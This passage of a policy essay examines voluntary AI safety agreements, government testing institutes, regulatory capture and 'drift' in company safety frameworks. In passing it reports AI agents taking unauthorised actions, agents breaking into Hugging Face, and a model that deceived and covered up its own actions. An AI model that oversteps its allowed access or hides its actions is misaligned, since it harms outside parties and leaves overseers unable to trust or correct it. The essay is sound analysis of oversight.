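The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself. The Associated Press puts British funding at about eight times the American, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. The difference probably comes from a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which the American centre spreads over two years. By either count, the United States, where most frontier developers are based, spends far less than Britain on testing their models.

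Funding makes a tester less dependent on developers in some ways. UK AISI has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion, so it can run large tests without asking a developer for machines. Its specialists find flaws that companies want to know about, which gives developers a reason to work with it again. The American centre also has respected scientists, including Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, but its small staff can examine less. More funding would not give either body access to a model that a company refuses to hand over.

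### Does consent open doors or keep testers quiet?

Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that a company shows a partner more than it would show an inspector. A law can require a developer to supply a model, but it is much harder to make the developer's best engineers explain which prompts bring out the model's most dangerous abilities. UK AISI says its close collaborations give it "privileged access" to how companies develop their models. If officials could use everything they learned to block a release, company lawyers would probably want to sit in on their conversations with engineers.

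Events in the spring of 2026 seem to support this view. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview by agreement and published an assessment in April. The model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model. Only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain knew far more about the model than the European Union did, although only the EU had a binding AI law.

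The comparison is weaker than it looks. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS doubted that the AI Act covered Mythos, since Anthropic had not made the model generally available in Europe and the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. European officials were therefore mostly asking for a favour, like the British, rather than using a clear right of access that then proved useless, and they had less to offer in return. In September, after months of talks, the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5, but it still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

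Critics reply that a tester who needs the next model will hesitate to criticise the current one, even if the company makes no threat. A director who hopes to receive a new model in three months may choose a milder word, leave a doubtful finding out of the public version, or accept a test period that is too short. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current testing methods suit companies better than the public or regulators. They were describing the whole field in 2024, not how UK AISI edits its reports.

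What UK AISI has published counts against the strong form of this criticism. It reported that agents from two of its most important partners had taken unauthorised actions, which a timid institute would be unlikely to publish. In the American case, fear of offending a company does not explain the testers' silence, because the White House told them to stop publishing and at least one large developer wanted them to have more power. Milder self-censorship, however, would be almost impossible to detect from outside, because readers cannot see what was left out.

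Both views could be right. Consent may let testers learn more but make them say less in public. This might be a good trade-off for flaws like those in GPT-5, which the company could fix before launch. It would be a bad one for a flaw that takes six months to fix, because the company would have a strong reason to launch anyway and the public would not know enough to object.

An auditor with clearance could help settle the matter by using the testers' files to compare the report a company received with the public version, and noting who asked for each change. Cuts that remove attack instructions or trade secrets would be harmless. If the cuts mostly removed criticism, especially just before the institute needed access to another model, the critics would have a strong case. Parliament is not close to carrying out such a check. In September the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee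 complained to the institute's director that his committee had been waiting almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it had requested (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

A public record of access would be easier to produce. For each model, the institute could state when it asked for access, when the model arrived, which version it got, and what the company refused. After several years, readers could see whether companies gave less access after harsh reports than after mild ones. There is little evidence so far. Two developers faced criticism in August 2026, and one of them withheld its next model, probably because of American policy rather than the criticism.

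To find out whether consent leads to deeper access, one would compare what a company gives testers who need its consent with what it gives testers who have a legal right to access, for the same model in the same month. If the company gave British government testers the helpful-only version and long talks with its engineers, but gave a regulator with a clear legal right only the finished product and written answers, defenders of consent would have solid evidence. If both received the same access, there would be little reason to accept the uncertainty of relying on consent.

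## What counts as drift toward industry priorities

A record of access could show that companies gave government testers less access each year. Someone would still have to judge whether the public lost anything as a result and whether the companies caused the decline. Scholars who study ordinary regulators have faced both problems since at least the 1950s. They call it *regulatory capture* when an industry's influence leads regulation to serve the industry instead of the public.

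### How to prove capture

Much of the debate goes back to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler. He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and gets it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. According to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, although later writers closely identified his article with the idea.

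Stigler also held that researchers should infer a regulation's real purpose from who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider this far too casual. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone looking for winners will almost always find some. For example, the 2023 commitments brought the companies good publicity. Under Stigler's method, that would be a clue that the commitments existed to benefit the companies, but commitments that made everyone safer would have brought the same publicity.

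Under Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition, capture occurs when regulation, as written or applied, repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should describe the public interest clearly enough for others to dispute the description, then show that policy moved away from that interest. They also have to show that the industry wanted the shift and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

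A document can show that an industry hoped for weak oversight without showing that it got it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission supervising the railroads satisfied the public even though its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would take the railroads' view more and more as it aged. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss object that Olney was only making a prediction. By the same reasoning, an email in which an AI executive hoped that a pledge would keep Congress from acting would be evidence of a motive, but not of the pledge's effect.

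Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent means some real cases of capture will go unidentified. They accept this because they think people allege capture too often and on too little evidence.

Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit, but the public still gains. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. If UK AISI softened a few reports to keep its access but still got companies to fix dangerous flaws, that would be weak capture, and closing the institute would leave the public worse off.

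An industry can also influence policy by preventing regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what capture might look like. The experts worried mainly about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that favors some goals too heavily over others. A voluntary agreement could contribute to a lack of regulation by making a law seem unnecessary, even if every company kept its word and the text never changed. Assessing drift therefore requires examining an agreement's effect on legislation separately from its text and companies' compliance.

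### Four conditions for drift

The test for capture assumes that a public body makes or applies the rules. In many voluntary arrangements, the companies do this themselves. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that when developers write the standards, run the tests and decide what to do about the results, there is nothing outside the industry for the industry to capture. Such an arrangement can still get worse, and *drift* is a better word for that. An agreement has drifted if it meets four conditions:

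1. *Purpose.* The agreement has a stated public purpose, such as keeping severe risks below a threshold.
2. *Change.* Its text, its usual reading, its application or its agenda is different from what it was at an earlier date.
3. *Direction.* The difference takes the agreement away from its purpose and toward what the companies want. A change that helps both the companies and the public does not count.
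4. *Cause.* The companies' influence accounts for an appreciable part of the change.

Drift is a less serious charge than capture because it can happen without anyone intending it. When an official drops a demand for fear of losing access to the next model, the agreement drifts, even if the company never asked for the concession.

Several other problems resemble drift, including agreements that were weak from the start. The 2023 promise to "work toward" sharing information required almost nothing when the companies made it, and it requires almost nothing now. A critic can fairly complain about that, but it isn't drift, because the requirement hasn't changed.

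A company may also break a promise without the promise itself changing, as xAI apparently did when it released Grok 4 without a model card. Non-compliance becomes drift if officials get used to it and stop asking for the missing model card, because they are then applying the agreement differently.

Sometimes a government redirects an agreement for its own political ends. The White House told the US centre to stop publishing its assessments. Companies with unflattering results may have been relieved, but their relief would not show that they caused the decision, and OpenAI had wanted the centre to have more responsibilities.

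Honest revision after new evidence is the hardest kind of change to distinguish from drift, because it can also make things easier for the company. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of improving their methods. The same revision added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research. A company that tightens some rules and relaxes others in response to experience deserves more trust than one whose revisions always save it money.

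A May 2025 revision is more suspicious. In the same month that Anthropic first put its stricter security standard, ASL-3, into force, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from many users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. This may be correct, but the company reached that conclusion just as the broader duty was about to become a burden. Rost notes that no outside body was in a position to object or demand a justification.

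### Choosing a baseline

Judging whether an agreement has moved away from the public interest requires some idea of what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether to base it on the repeated decisions of democratic majorities or on economists' calculations of welfare. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Policy is then captured when it serves the industry instead of the statute's purpose.

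A voluntary agreement has no such statute. The closest substitute is its stated purpose, but the companies helped negotiate it. If they got officials to weaken the purpose before anyone signed, the baseline already favours them, and a comparison with it would show no drift.

Rost avoids this problem by taking his standards from political theory. He asks whether the people bound by an arrangement could accept the reasons for its decisions, whether an independent body can demand explanations and impose consequences, and whether outsiders can correct or stop the AI system. He also asks whether the people affected can contest decisions, whether authority lies at the right level of government, and whether the arrangement would survive if one of its parts failed.

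By these standards, the companies' voluntary commitments fail on four counts. Rost rates them "strained", meaning partly successful but with serious gaps, on the other two, correction and the level of authority. Companies can fix their own models, but Rost concedes that correction could reasonably be called a failure too, because nobody outside can force them to do it. UK AISI fails only on correction, since it cannot make a company change or withhold a model. Rost rates the institute adequate on accountability, mainly because it publishes its tools and many of its findings.

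Rost compared six arrangements, developing the criteria and making all 36 ratings himself. He warns that another analyst might judge the borderline cases differently. He also cannot tell whether voluntary commitments do badly because they are voluntary or because the most capable models are hard to oversee.

A bigger limitation for measuring drift is that he rates each arrangement only once. The 2023 commitments would presumably have failed most of his tests on the day they were made, since nobody outside the companies could enforce them. His ratings are therefore good evidence that the arrangements were weak from the start. They could become evidence of drift if several analysts repeated them every year.

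Even a public baseline will not satisfy everyone. Someone worried mostly about discrimination and someone worried mostly about biological weapons will disagree about whether a testing body has improved by concentrating on weapons. The most workable baseline is the purpose the parties first stated, accompanied by a separate list of what that purpose left out. Readers who reject the baseline can then see which conclusions would change.

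### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. The company promised to adopt stricter safeguards before going further if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, and to pause if it could not put them in place. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this policy with version 3.0. The table compares the two, based mainly on Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI.

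| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training and release if the safeguards for the next level are not ready | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it does not yet match |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended to the whole industry; no promise by Anthropic alone |
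| Models that could replace a junior AI researcher | Written case that the company has made the risk acceptable | No separate threshold; a similar case recommended to the industry for much more capable models |
| Public reporting | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, also covering some models used only internally |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for later levels, mostly undefined | A public list of specific goals, which are not binding |

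The company did not lower any existing safeguard. It also promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost was comparable.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these tests could not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave unclear results, and the company had more powerful models by the time they ended. Federal politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build without government help.

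The main argument against one developer pausing alone is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If a careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Williams and Freund mention that the old policy also gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger a costly pause.

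The old pledge was also less firm than many people thought. The 2023 version made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but that it had been easy to mistake it for a binding promise.

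At Seoul, Anthropic had also promised governments that it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The text makes no exception for cases where competitors are careless. It does let companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did at length. In AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), that permission begins with "Given the evolving state of the science". The ambiguity of biological tests is a scientific reason, but competition and the political climate are not. If the clause covered any change a company explained, as a company could argue, a signatory could explain away the promise to stop, and the most demanding part of the Seoul text would have no force.

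The conditions of purpose and change are easy to confirm, and so is cause, since Anthropic writes its own policy. Whether this counts as drift therefore depends on direction. Anthropic freed itself from a pledge that might one day have made it give up its place at the frontier, and took on reporting duties that are much less demanding. It replies that pausing alone could make the world less safe, in which case dropping the pledge would serve the original purpose. But it concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic weakened the pledge because of a forecast about its competitors, and acting on that forecast also served its commercial interest.

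The company's promise to stop has therefore drifted, while its promises on disclosure have improved. Williams and Freund ended up fairly positive about the rewrite because they prefer honesty to a promise the company would not keep. That is a reasonable argument that the new policy is better than pretending, but the company still weakened its promise by openly withdrawing it. The change would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since no public rule or regulator changed.

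Anthropic has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several more times, according to the change log in the July 2026 edition. In April it added that it might pause in situations the policy does not list. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. In July it promised to show the complete reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as it had promised before.

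One of Anthropic's non-binding goals was to build a system that finds ways around the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as paid outside testers do. Anthropic declared this goal met on 6 October, almost three months early, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). This suggests that a non-binding goal can motivate a company, although Anthropic set the goal and judged the result.

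### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI added a similar exception to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

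Under the clause, a company assesses how much risk its model adds to a world that already contains a rival's dangerous model, rather than whether its model's risk is below a fixed threshold, as under the Seoul text. This is partly reasonable, because if anyone can download a model that helps design a virus, a second company protects few people by withholding the same ability.

But the least careful company then sets the standard. Suppose Alder, the lax developer from the earlier example, releases a model with hardly any protection against hackers. Birch may now lower its safeguards to slightly above Alder's level. Hackers who had trouble using Alder's model, perhaps because it was slow or expensive, then have another to try. Birch may honestly judge that it has added little risk, but it makes that judgement while losing customers to Alder.

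OpenAI changed the text itself, and the change gives it freedom to compete by loosening a fixed limit on risk. The clause therefore counts as drift in the text, although its conditions make it a mild case. Whether OpenAI's practice has also drifted depends on how it uses the clause. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI based its defence on the wording of its framework, not on a rival's carelessness.

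### New names and mandates for the testing bodies

British ministers set up the UK AI Safety Institute without legislation in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Rost counts two changes of mandate within those 15 months. The institute moved from AI safety in general toward national security, and it stopped working on bias, discrimination and wider harms to society.

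Developers may have welcomed this, because complaints about bias concern products they sell to employers, banks and the public. However, the institute kept the work most likely to delay a launch, such as testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Sunak's list of dangers in 2023 had also begun with chemical and biological weapons, so the new mandate looks like a narrower version of the original purpose, though it is a loss by any standard that gives equal weight to discrimination.

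There is little evidence that industry caused the renaming. Britain signed its memorandum with Anthropic in the same month, and a critic could easily link the two events. Carpenter and Moss compare this kind of inference to convicting a son of his father's murder only because neighbours heard them quarrelling days earlier. The quarrel would give the police a suspect, but it would not be enough to convict him. Britain and the United States also declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit that February, which suggests a wider change in what governments wanted. On the available evidence, the British case is redirection by a government.

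The American change is a much stronger case of movement toward industry priorities than the British one. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed the word "safety" from the institute's name and made the new centre the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. It also told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That task is not necessary for testing models for danger, and companies that sell abroad have an obvious interest in it.

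The companies may have had some influence on the change in the institute's mission. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House for a voluntary partnership with the government, perhaps run by a reworked institute, and for relief from state AI laws. But President Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and he would probably have changed the institute's mission without OpenAI's encouragement. A request followed by a similar decision is better evidence of influence than timing alone, but it does not show how much the request mattered. Internal drafts of the mandate could show this, especially if they contained wording from company proposals.

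The American mandate therefore moved toward the industry's interests, probably for political reasons, though how much the companies contributed is unknown. By September 2026 the centre was a "bit player" in the debates over AI, according to Sanger, although OpenAI had called for a stronger centre that summer.

### From the 2023 commitments to the Accord

The Accord provides for more outside auditing but less disclosure than the 2023 commitments, and it does not amend them. The companies said in 2023 that their promises would last until regulation covered the same issues, and nobody has released them from those promises. The promise to report publicly on models' capabilities and limitations is repeated in the Seoul text, which all six signatories of the Accord have also signed. The Accord therefore would not excuse a signatory that stopped publishing these reports.

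The danger is that officials will ask companies only about the Accord's milestones and never about the older reports. The duty to inform the public would then weaken, even though no one had repealed it. Reviewers could detect this by checking whether the six companies still publish a report on the day of each major release.

Replacing public reports with audits delivered to a company's board favors the industry in some ways and burdens it in others. A company that expects bad results would rather have an auditor report them to its board than publish them. But a good audit costs more than a report the company writes about itself, and it examines records the company would never include in one. People who think public pressure keeps companies careful will see the change as a loss, while those who think most public reports are too polished to be useful may see it as a gain.

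There is little evidence on why the Accord's terms turned out as they did. Sanger reports that many of the executives were already taking the steps in the Accord, so the text required few sacrifices, as an industry-friendly draft would. But at least one signatory had publicly asked for more than the government obtained. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued a few weeks before the Accord for slowing development until the industry had rogue agents under control, and the text does not call for a slowdown.

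Part of the difference came from the change of president. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that Biden's team knew voluntary pledges would not be enough and followed them with an executive order. Trump revoked the order. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, praised the Accord as "far better than waiting years for some international agreement".

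Drift toward industry priorities is unproven for the Accord as a whole. It is more plausible for disclosure alone, where the change favors the companies, but confirming it would require finding out who left the public reports out of the draft and why.

### When companies ask for more restraint

AI companies slowed themselves down several times in 2026, which would not be expected if they steadily pulled every agreement toward their own interests. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios reported. At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI abandoned a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model showed high levels of deception, including covering up its own actions. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules that month, according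 to Reuters.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later models. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

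A six-week delay matters in this industry. Amodei estimates that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and that six to twelve months separate American from Chinese models. Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic accepted the kind of delay it had warned could leave a careful company behind. This weakens the claim that dropping the pledge made a pause unlikely. But a company that pauses by choice also decides when to resume, and the public cannot hold it to conditions it never promised to meet.

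The delay may also have been good for business. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, and its value had fallen from $2 trillion on the first day to around $1.3 trillion. Investors may have decided that an accident would cost more than a delay, or they may have liked the attention. Amodei called the delays costly. The rise in the share price cannot show why he ordered them, just as good publicity could not show why companies signed in 2023.

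Companies that call for regulation have long been suspected of seeking an advantage over competitors. Carpenter and Moss recount the economist W. Kip Viscusi's explanation of why large American textile firms stopped opposing strict limits on cotton dust. The firms had already paid for the equipment, and any newcomer would have to pay for it too. Amodei's proposals could give Anthropic a similar advantage. He wants mandatory risk assessments, independent tests and evaluators with employee-like access, and Anthropic has already moved in this direction. A small competitor cannot transfer a hundred engineers to safety work. A national law could also replace stricter state laws if Congress wrote it that way, which would suit a company that is fighting California in court.

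Carpenter and Moss warn that protection from newcomers is only one possible reason for companies to support a rule. Companies may also support it because it works or because they have learned to live with it. Some of Anthropic's proposals would make little sense for a company that mainly wanted to keep newcomers out. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block commercial releases and even internal training, a power that would threaten the largest developers first. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

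None of these pauses and proposals is drift, because they bring company practice or the law closer to the agreements' stated purpose, even if they also benefit the company. It would be drift if Congress passed a law that kept the expensive paperwork but left out the power to block a release, and lobbying records showed that the companies that had called for regulation had asked for that power to be removed.

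## The argument that voluntary agreements drift, premise by premise

Companies that pause their own training and call for national rules do not seem to be wearing down every agreement they sign. Critics can accept this, because their argument concerns incentives and works even if everyone acts in good faith. It has five premises:

1. *Harm.* A frontier developer bears only part of the harm it risks, and other people bear the rest.
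2. *Consent.* An agreement needs the developer's consent, so it cannot ask for more than the developer prefers to the alternative.
3. *Threat.* The alternative is usually a law. The legislative threat, meaning the chance of such a law as companies judge it, fades once they have signed.
4. *Dependence.* The state depends on the developers for information, staff, access to models and investment.
5. *Visibility.* Outsiders can rarely see when a developer departs from its promise.

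If all five premises are true, an agreement requires too little from the start, the developer has more and more reason to loosen it, officials have reason to let this happen, and few outsiders notice. Drift would then be normal, although showing that a particular agreement had drifted would still require evidence. Some conclusions follow from fewer premises.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
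| The agreement asks for too little from the start | Harm, consent |
| The developer loosens the agreement after signing | Harm, consent, threat |
| Officials tolerate the loosening or help with it | Dependence |
| The developer breaks the agreement unnoticed | Harm, visibility |

An agreement that was weak from the start, or that a developer secretly breaks, has not necessarily drifted. None of these conclusions shows that a law would work better, because officials who enforce laws also need the industry's information and staff.

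### Who pays for an accident

A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have good reason to be careful even without an agreement. But when OpenAI's agents escaped, they harmed another company, Hugging Face.

Courts can shift some of this cost back to the developer, as California is trying to do. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Anthropic's market value was around $1.3 trillion in November 2026. If one of its models contributed to a disaster that cost $10 trillion, the shareholders would lose their whole investment and most of the victims would get nothing. Liability therefore gives a developer the least reason to prevent the largest disasters, which governments made these agreements to avoid.

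Reputation may also make companies careful. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models a monopolist whose consumers care about the environmental quality of its products. The company may let quality slip if it deals with consumers only once, but when it deals with them repeatedly it can gain from building a good reputation, depending on what the consumers know.

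Businesses that use AI models buy them repeatedly, and many would leave a developer whose agents had broken into their systems. They have less reason to leave one whose model helped a stranger make a weapon, and they might never learn which model it was. Liability and reputation therefore weaken the premise much more for frequent accidents that people can trace to a company than for rare disasters.

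### The most a developer will accept

Even a developer that ignores harm to others may sign an agreement if it expects refusal to leave it worse off. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models this for polluters. A regulator and a company negotiate how much pollution the company will cut, knowing that a law may follow if they fail to agree.

The same reasoning can be applied to AI in a simplified form. Let *a* be the level of safety in the agreement, *C*(*a*) its cost to the developer, *L* the level that a law would impose, and *p* the probability of that law. The developer signs only if the agreement costs no more than the law would cost on average:

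*C*(*a*) ≤ *p* · *C*(*L*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety level *a* costs the developer *a*², and that a law would impose level 10, which costs 100. The developer then accepts any *a* for which *a*² ≤ 100*p*, so the highest level it will accept is 10√*p*.

| Probability of a law | Expected cost of refusing | Highest level the developer accepts | Average level if officials wait for a law |
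|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 8.9 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 7.1 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |

The table supports both sides of the debate. Critics can point out that the developer accepts the full 10 only when the law is certain. Defenders can reply that even a weak agreement gives more safety on average than waiting for a law that is unlikely to pass, as the last column shows.

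*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, an earlier working paper by Segerson and Miceli (1997), found that with a single company, some agreement always benefits both sides. In the example, at *p* = 0.5, officials who care only about the average level of safety prefer a certain safety level of 6 to an even chance of 10, and the developer prefers paying 36 to paying an expected 50. But both sides also gain at 5.1, so a developer that bargains well can end up with a level far below the 7.1 it would have accepted.

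Segerson and Miceli also found that a stronger threat generally raises the agreed level. If the threat is strong enough, the company may agree to the level that is best for society, partly because agreements leave companies free to find cheaper methods. If this freedom made every level of safety a fifth cheaper, the developer in the example would accept 7.9 at *p* = 0.5 and the full 10 at *p* = 0.8.

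The exact numbers depend on each further step in safety costing more than the one before. If every step cost the same, the developer would accept at most 5 at *p* = 0.5 and 1 at *p* = 0.1, and officials would gain nothing on average by settling instead of waiting for a law.

#### Rivals who gain from strict rules

The formula leaves out competitors. A developer that already takes expensive precautions may want a strict agreement because it would slow a careless rival. If slowing the rival were worth 20 to the developer in the example, the developer would accept 5.5 at *p* = 0.1 instead of 3.2. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn what they already do into regulation, so that competitors have to operate at the same level.

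This is a good objection to the idea that companies always want the weakest text. It applies less strongly to joint agreements, because the company that gains least from strictness can refuse to sign, and the others then have to weaken the text or proceed without that company. The Accord does not include Amodei's call to slow down development. This may be because some signatories wanted more than others would accept, although Trump's opposition to restraints could also explain the omission.

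A company that stays out may also benefit from the agreement. If the Accord kept Congress from legislating, Microsoft would escape the law without having signed. Segerson and Miceli found that such free-riding can make an agreement less likely. But *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) found that when an industry must meet a joint target to avoid a tax, some companies still have reason to take part even though others free-ride. The Accord's six signatories could therefore be acting rationally, but they would have less reason to stay if Microsoft began to win their customers.

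### When the threat fades

An agreement could drift if *p* falls after signing. Suppose the developer signs at 7.1 when *p* is 0.5, and *p* then falls to 0.1. Keeping the agreement still costs 50, but the expected cost of a law is now only 10, so the developer could save up to 40 by leaving.

The developer could weaken the agreement without openly leaving it. It could ask for a new agreement at 3.2, which officials might accept because they have little left to threaten it with. Or, if the text promises only "robust" controls, it could reduce its efforts to 3.2 and call the result robust, which would change how the text is usually read without changing its wording.

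This result depends on what happens after a breach. The developer would stay at 7.1 if the contract imposed a penalty of 40, or if the legislature responded to a breach by making a law as likely as it was when the developer signed. An agreement can therefore survive years in which nobody talks about legislation, as long as the developer expects lawmakers to return to the subject if it breaches the agreement.

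Time weakens this threat too, because a law takes years to pass. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, modelled agreements that no court enforces. If the company breaks its promise, the regulator can only ask the legislature for a law, so the company keeps its promise only if

*C*(*a*) ≤ *δ* · [*C*(*L*) + *x*].

Here *x* is what the company would spend on lobbying to soften the law, and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares today about a later cost. A company with a low *δ* may sign without intending to comply, just to delay the law. Frontier developers could well have a low *δ*. If a lead of a few months determines who wins customers, a law three years away may be too distant to matter to them.

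In Glachant's model, lobbying has two opposite effects. It weakens the law, which makes an agreement look better by comparison, but a weaker law is also a milder punishment for breaking the agreement. In an earlier version of the model, where environmentalists and polluters compete to influence the legislature, Glachant found that a beneficial agreement always emerges and does better than the law (*Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, 2003). Once he allowed companies to break their promises, that result held only under some conditions.

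The conditions under which agreements do better than laws changed between the two versions. In the 2004 paper, when the legislature responds strongly to lobbying, agreements do better if the polluter discounts future costs heavily. In the later article, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, Glachant found that they do better when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. Neither model is a sound basis for choosing between a law and an agreement for AI.

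#### Has the threat faded since 2023?

Signing could weaken the threat of regulation by persuading legislators that the companies are already handling the problem. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 worried about this. One said that announcements such as the 2023 commitments and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Another thought companies chose examples of responsible conduct partly to suggest that government had less need to intervene.

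Events since then fit this only partly. The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024 and California passed SB 53 in 2025, after the largest developers had signed voluntary agreements. A strict federal law probably did become less likely, but the election of a president who opposed one is a more obvious cause than the agreements.

Why the threat faded matters for the charge of drift but less for the company's incentives, since a developer saves the same amount whether the cause was its pledge or an election. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause and cited the turn in federal politics, among other reasons, as one would expect from the bargaining model.

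Under the model, companies also have reason to accept more when a strict law becomes more likely. The attack on Hugging Face may have made one more likely. In the months after it, federal and state officials investigated or sued developers, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, and six companies accepted the Accord and then dates for carrying it out. The model therefore supports the claim that agreements tighten and loosen with the threat of legislation, which is weaker than the claim that they steadily decay.

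### A race in which voluntary commitments do better

In the bargaining model, a company negotiates with the state. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) instead studies AI developers who make agreements with each other. It concludes that voluntary commitments do better than punishing everyone who takes risks, provided that those who break them face sanctions.

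In one model, two teams race to build a valuable AI system. A team can take precautions, which cost money and take time, or skip them and work *s* times as fast. The winner gets a large prize, which the teams share if they finish together. If the winner skipped precautions, it has a probability *r* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it gained.

When the prize is large, two reckless teams do better than two careful ones if *s*(1 − *r*) > 1, where *s* is a reckless team's speed relative to a careful one and *r* is its risk of a disaster that loses it everything. Han and colleagues mostly use *s* = 1.5, which makes recklessness better for the pair if the risk is below about 33 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, both teams would be better off if both were careful, but each is tempted to overtake the other, so recklessness spreads. Above 78 percent, teams become careful without any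 rules.

Only the middle range needs intervention, but a regulator may not know how large the risk is. If it punishes all recklessness cheaply and effectively, it also stops risk-taking in the low range, where taking risks benefits the teams. If the punishment is less effective, recklessness remains common in much of the middle range.

Han and colleagues therefore let teams decide before the race whether to promise to be careful. The promise takes effect only if both teams make it. A competitor, or an institution such as the European Union, may slow down a team that breaks its promise, but a team that never promised goes unpunished. In simulations of 100 teams that tend to copy whoever does well, most teams openly take risks when the risk is low. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most common teams are those that promise, keep their word and punish cheats. When the risk is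 higher still, most teams are careful without promising.

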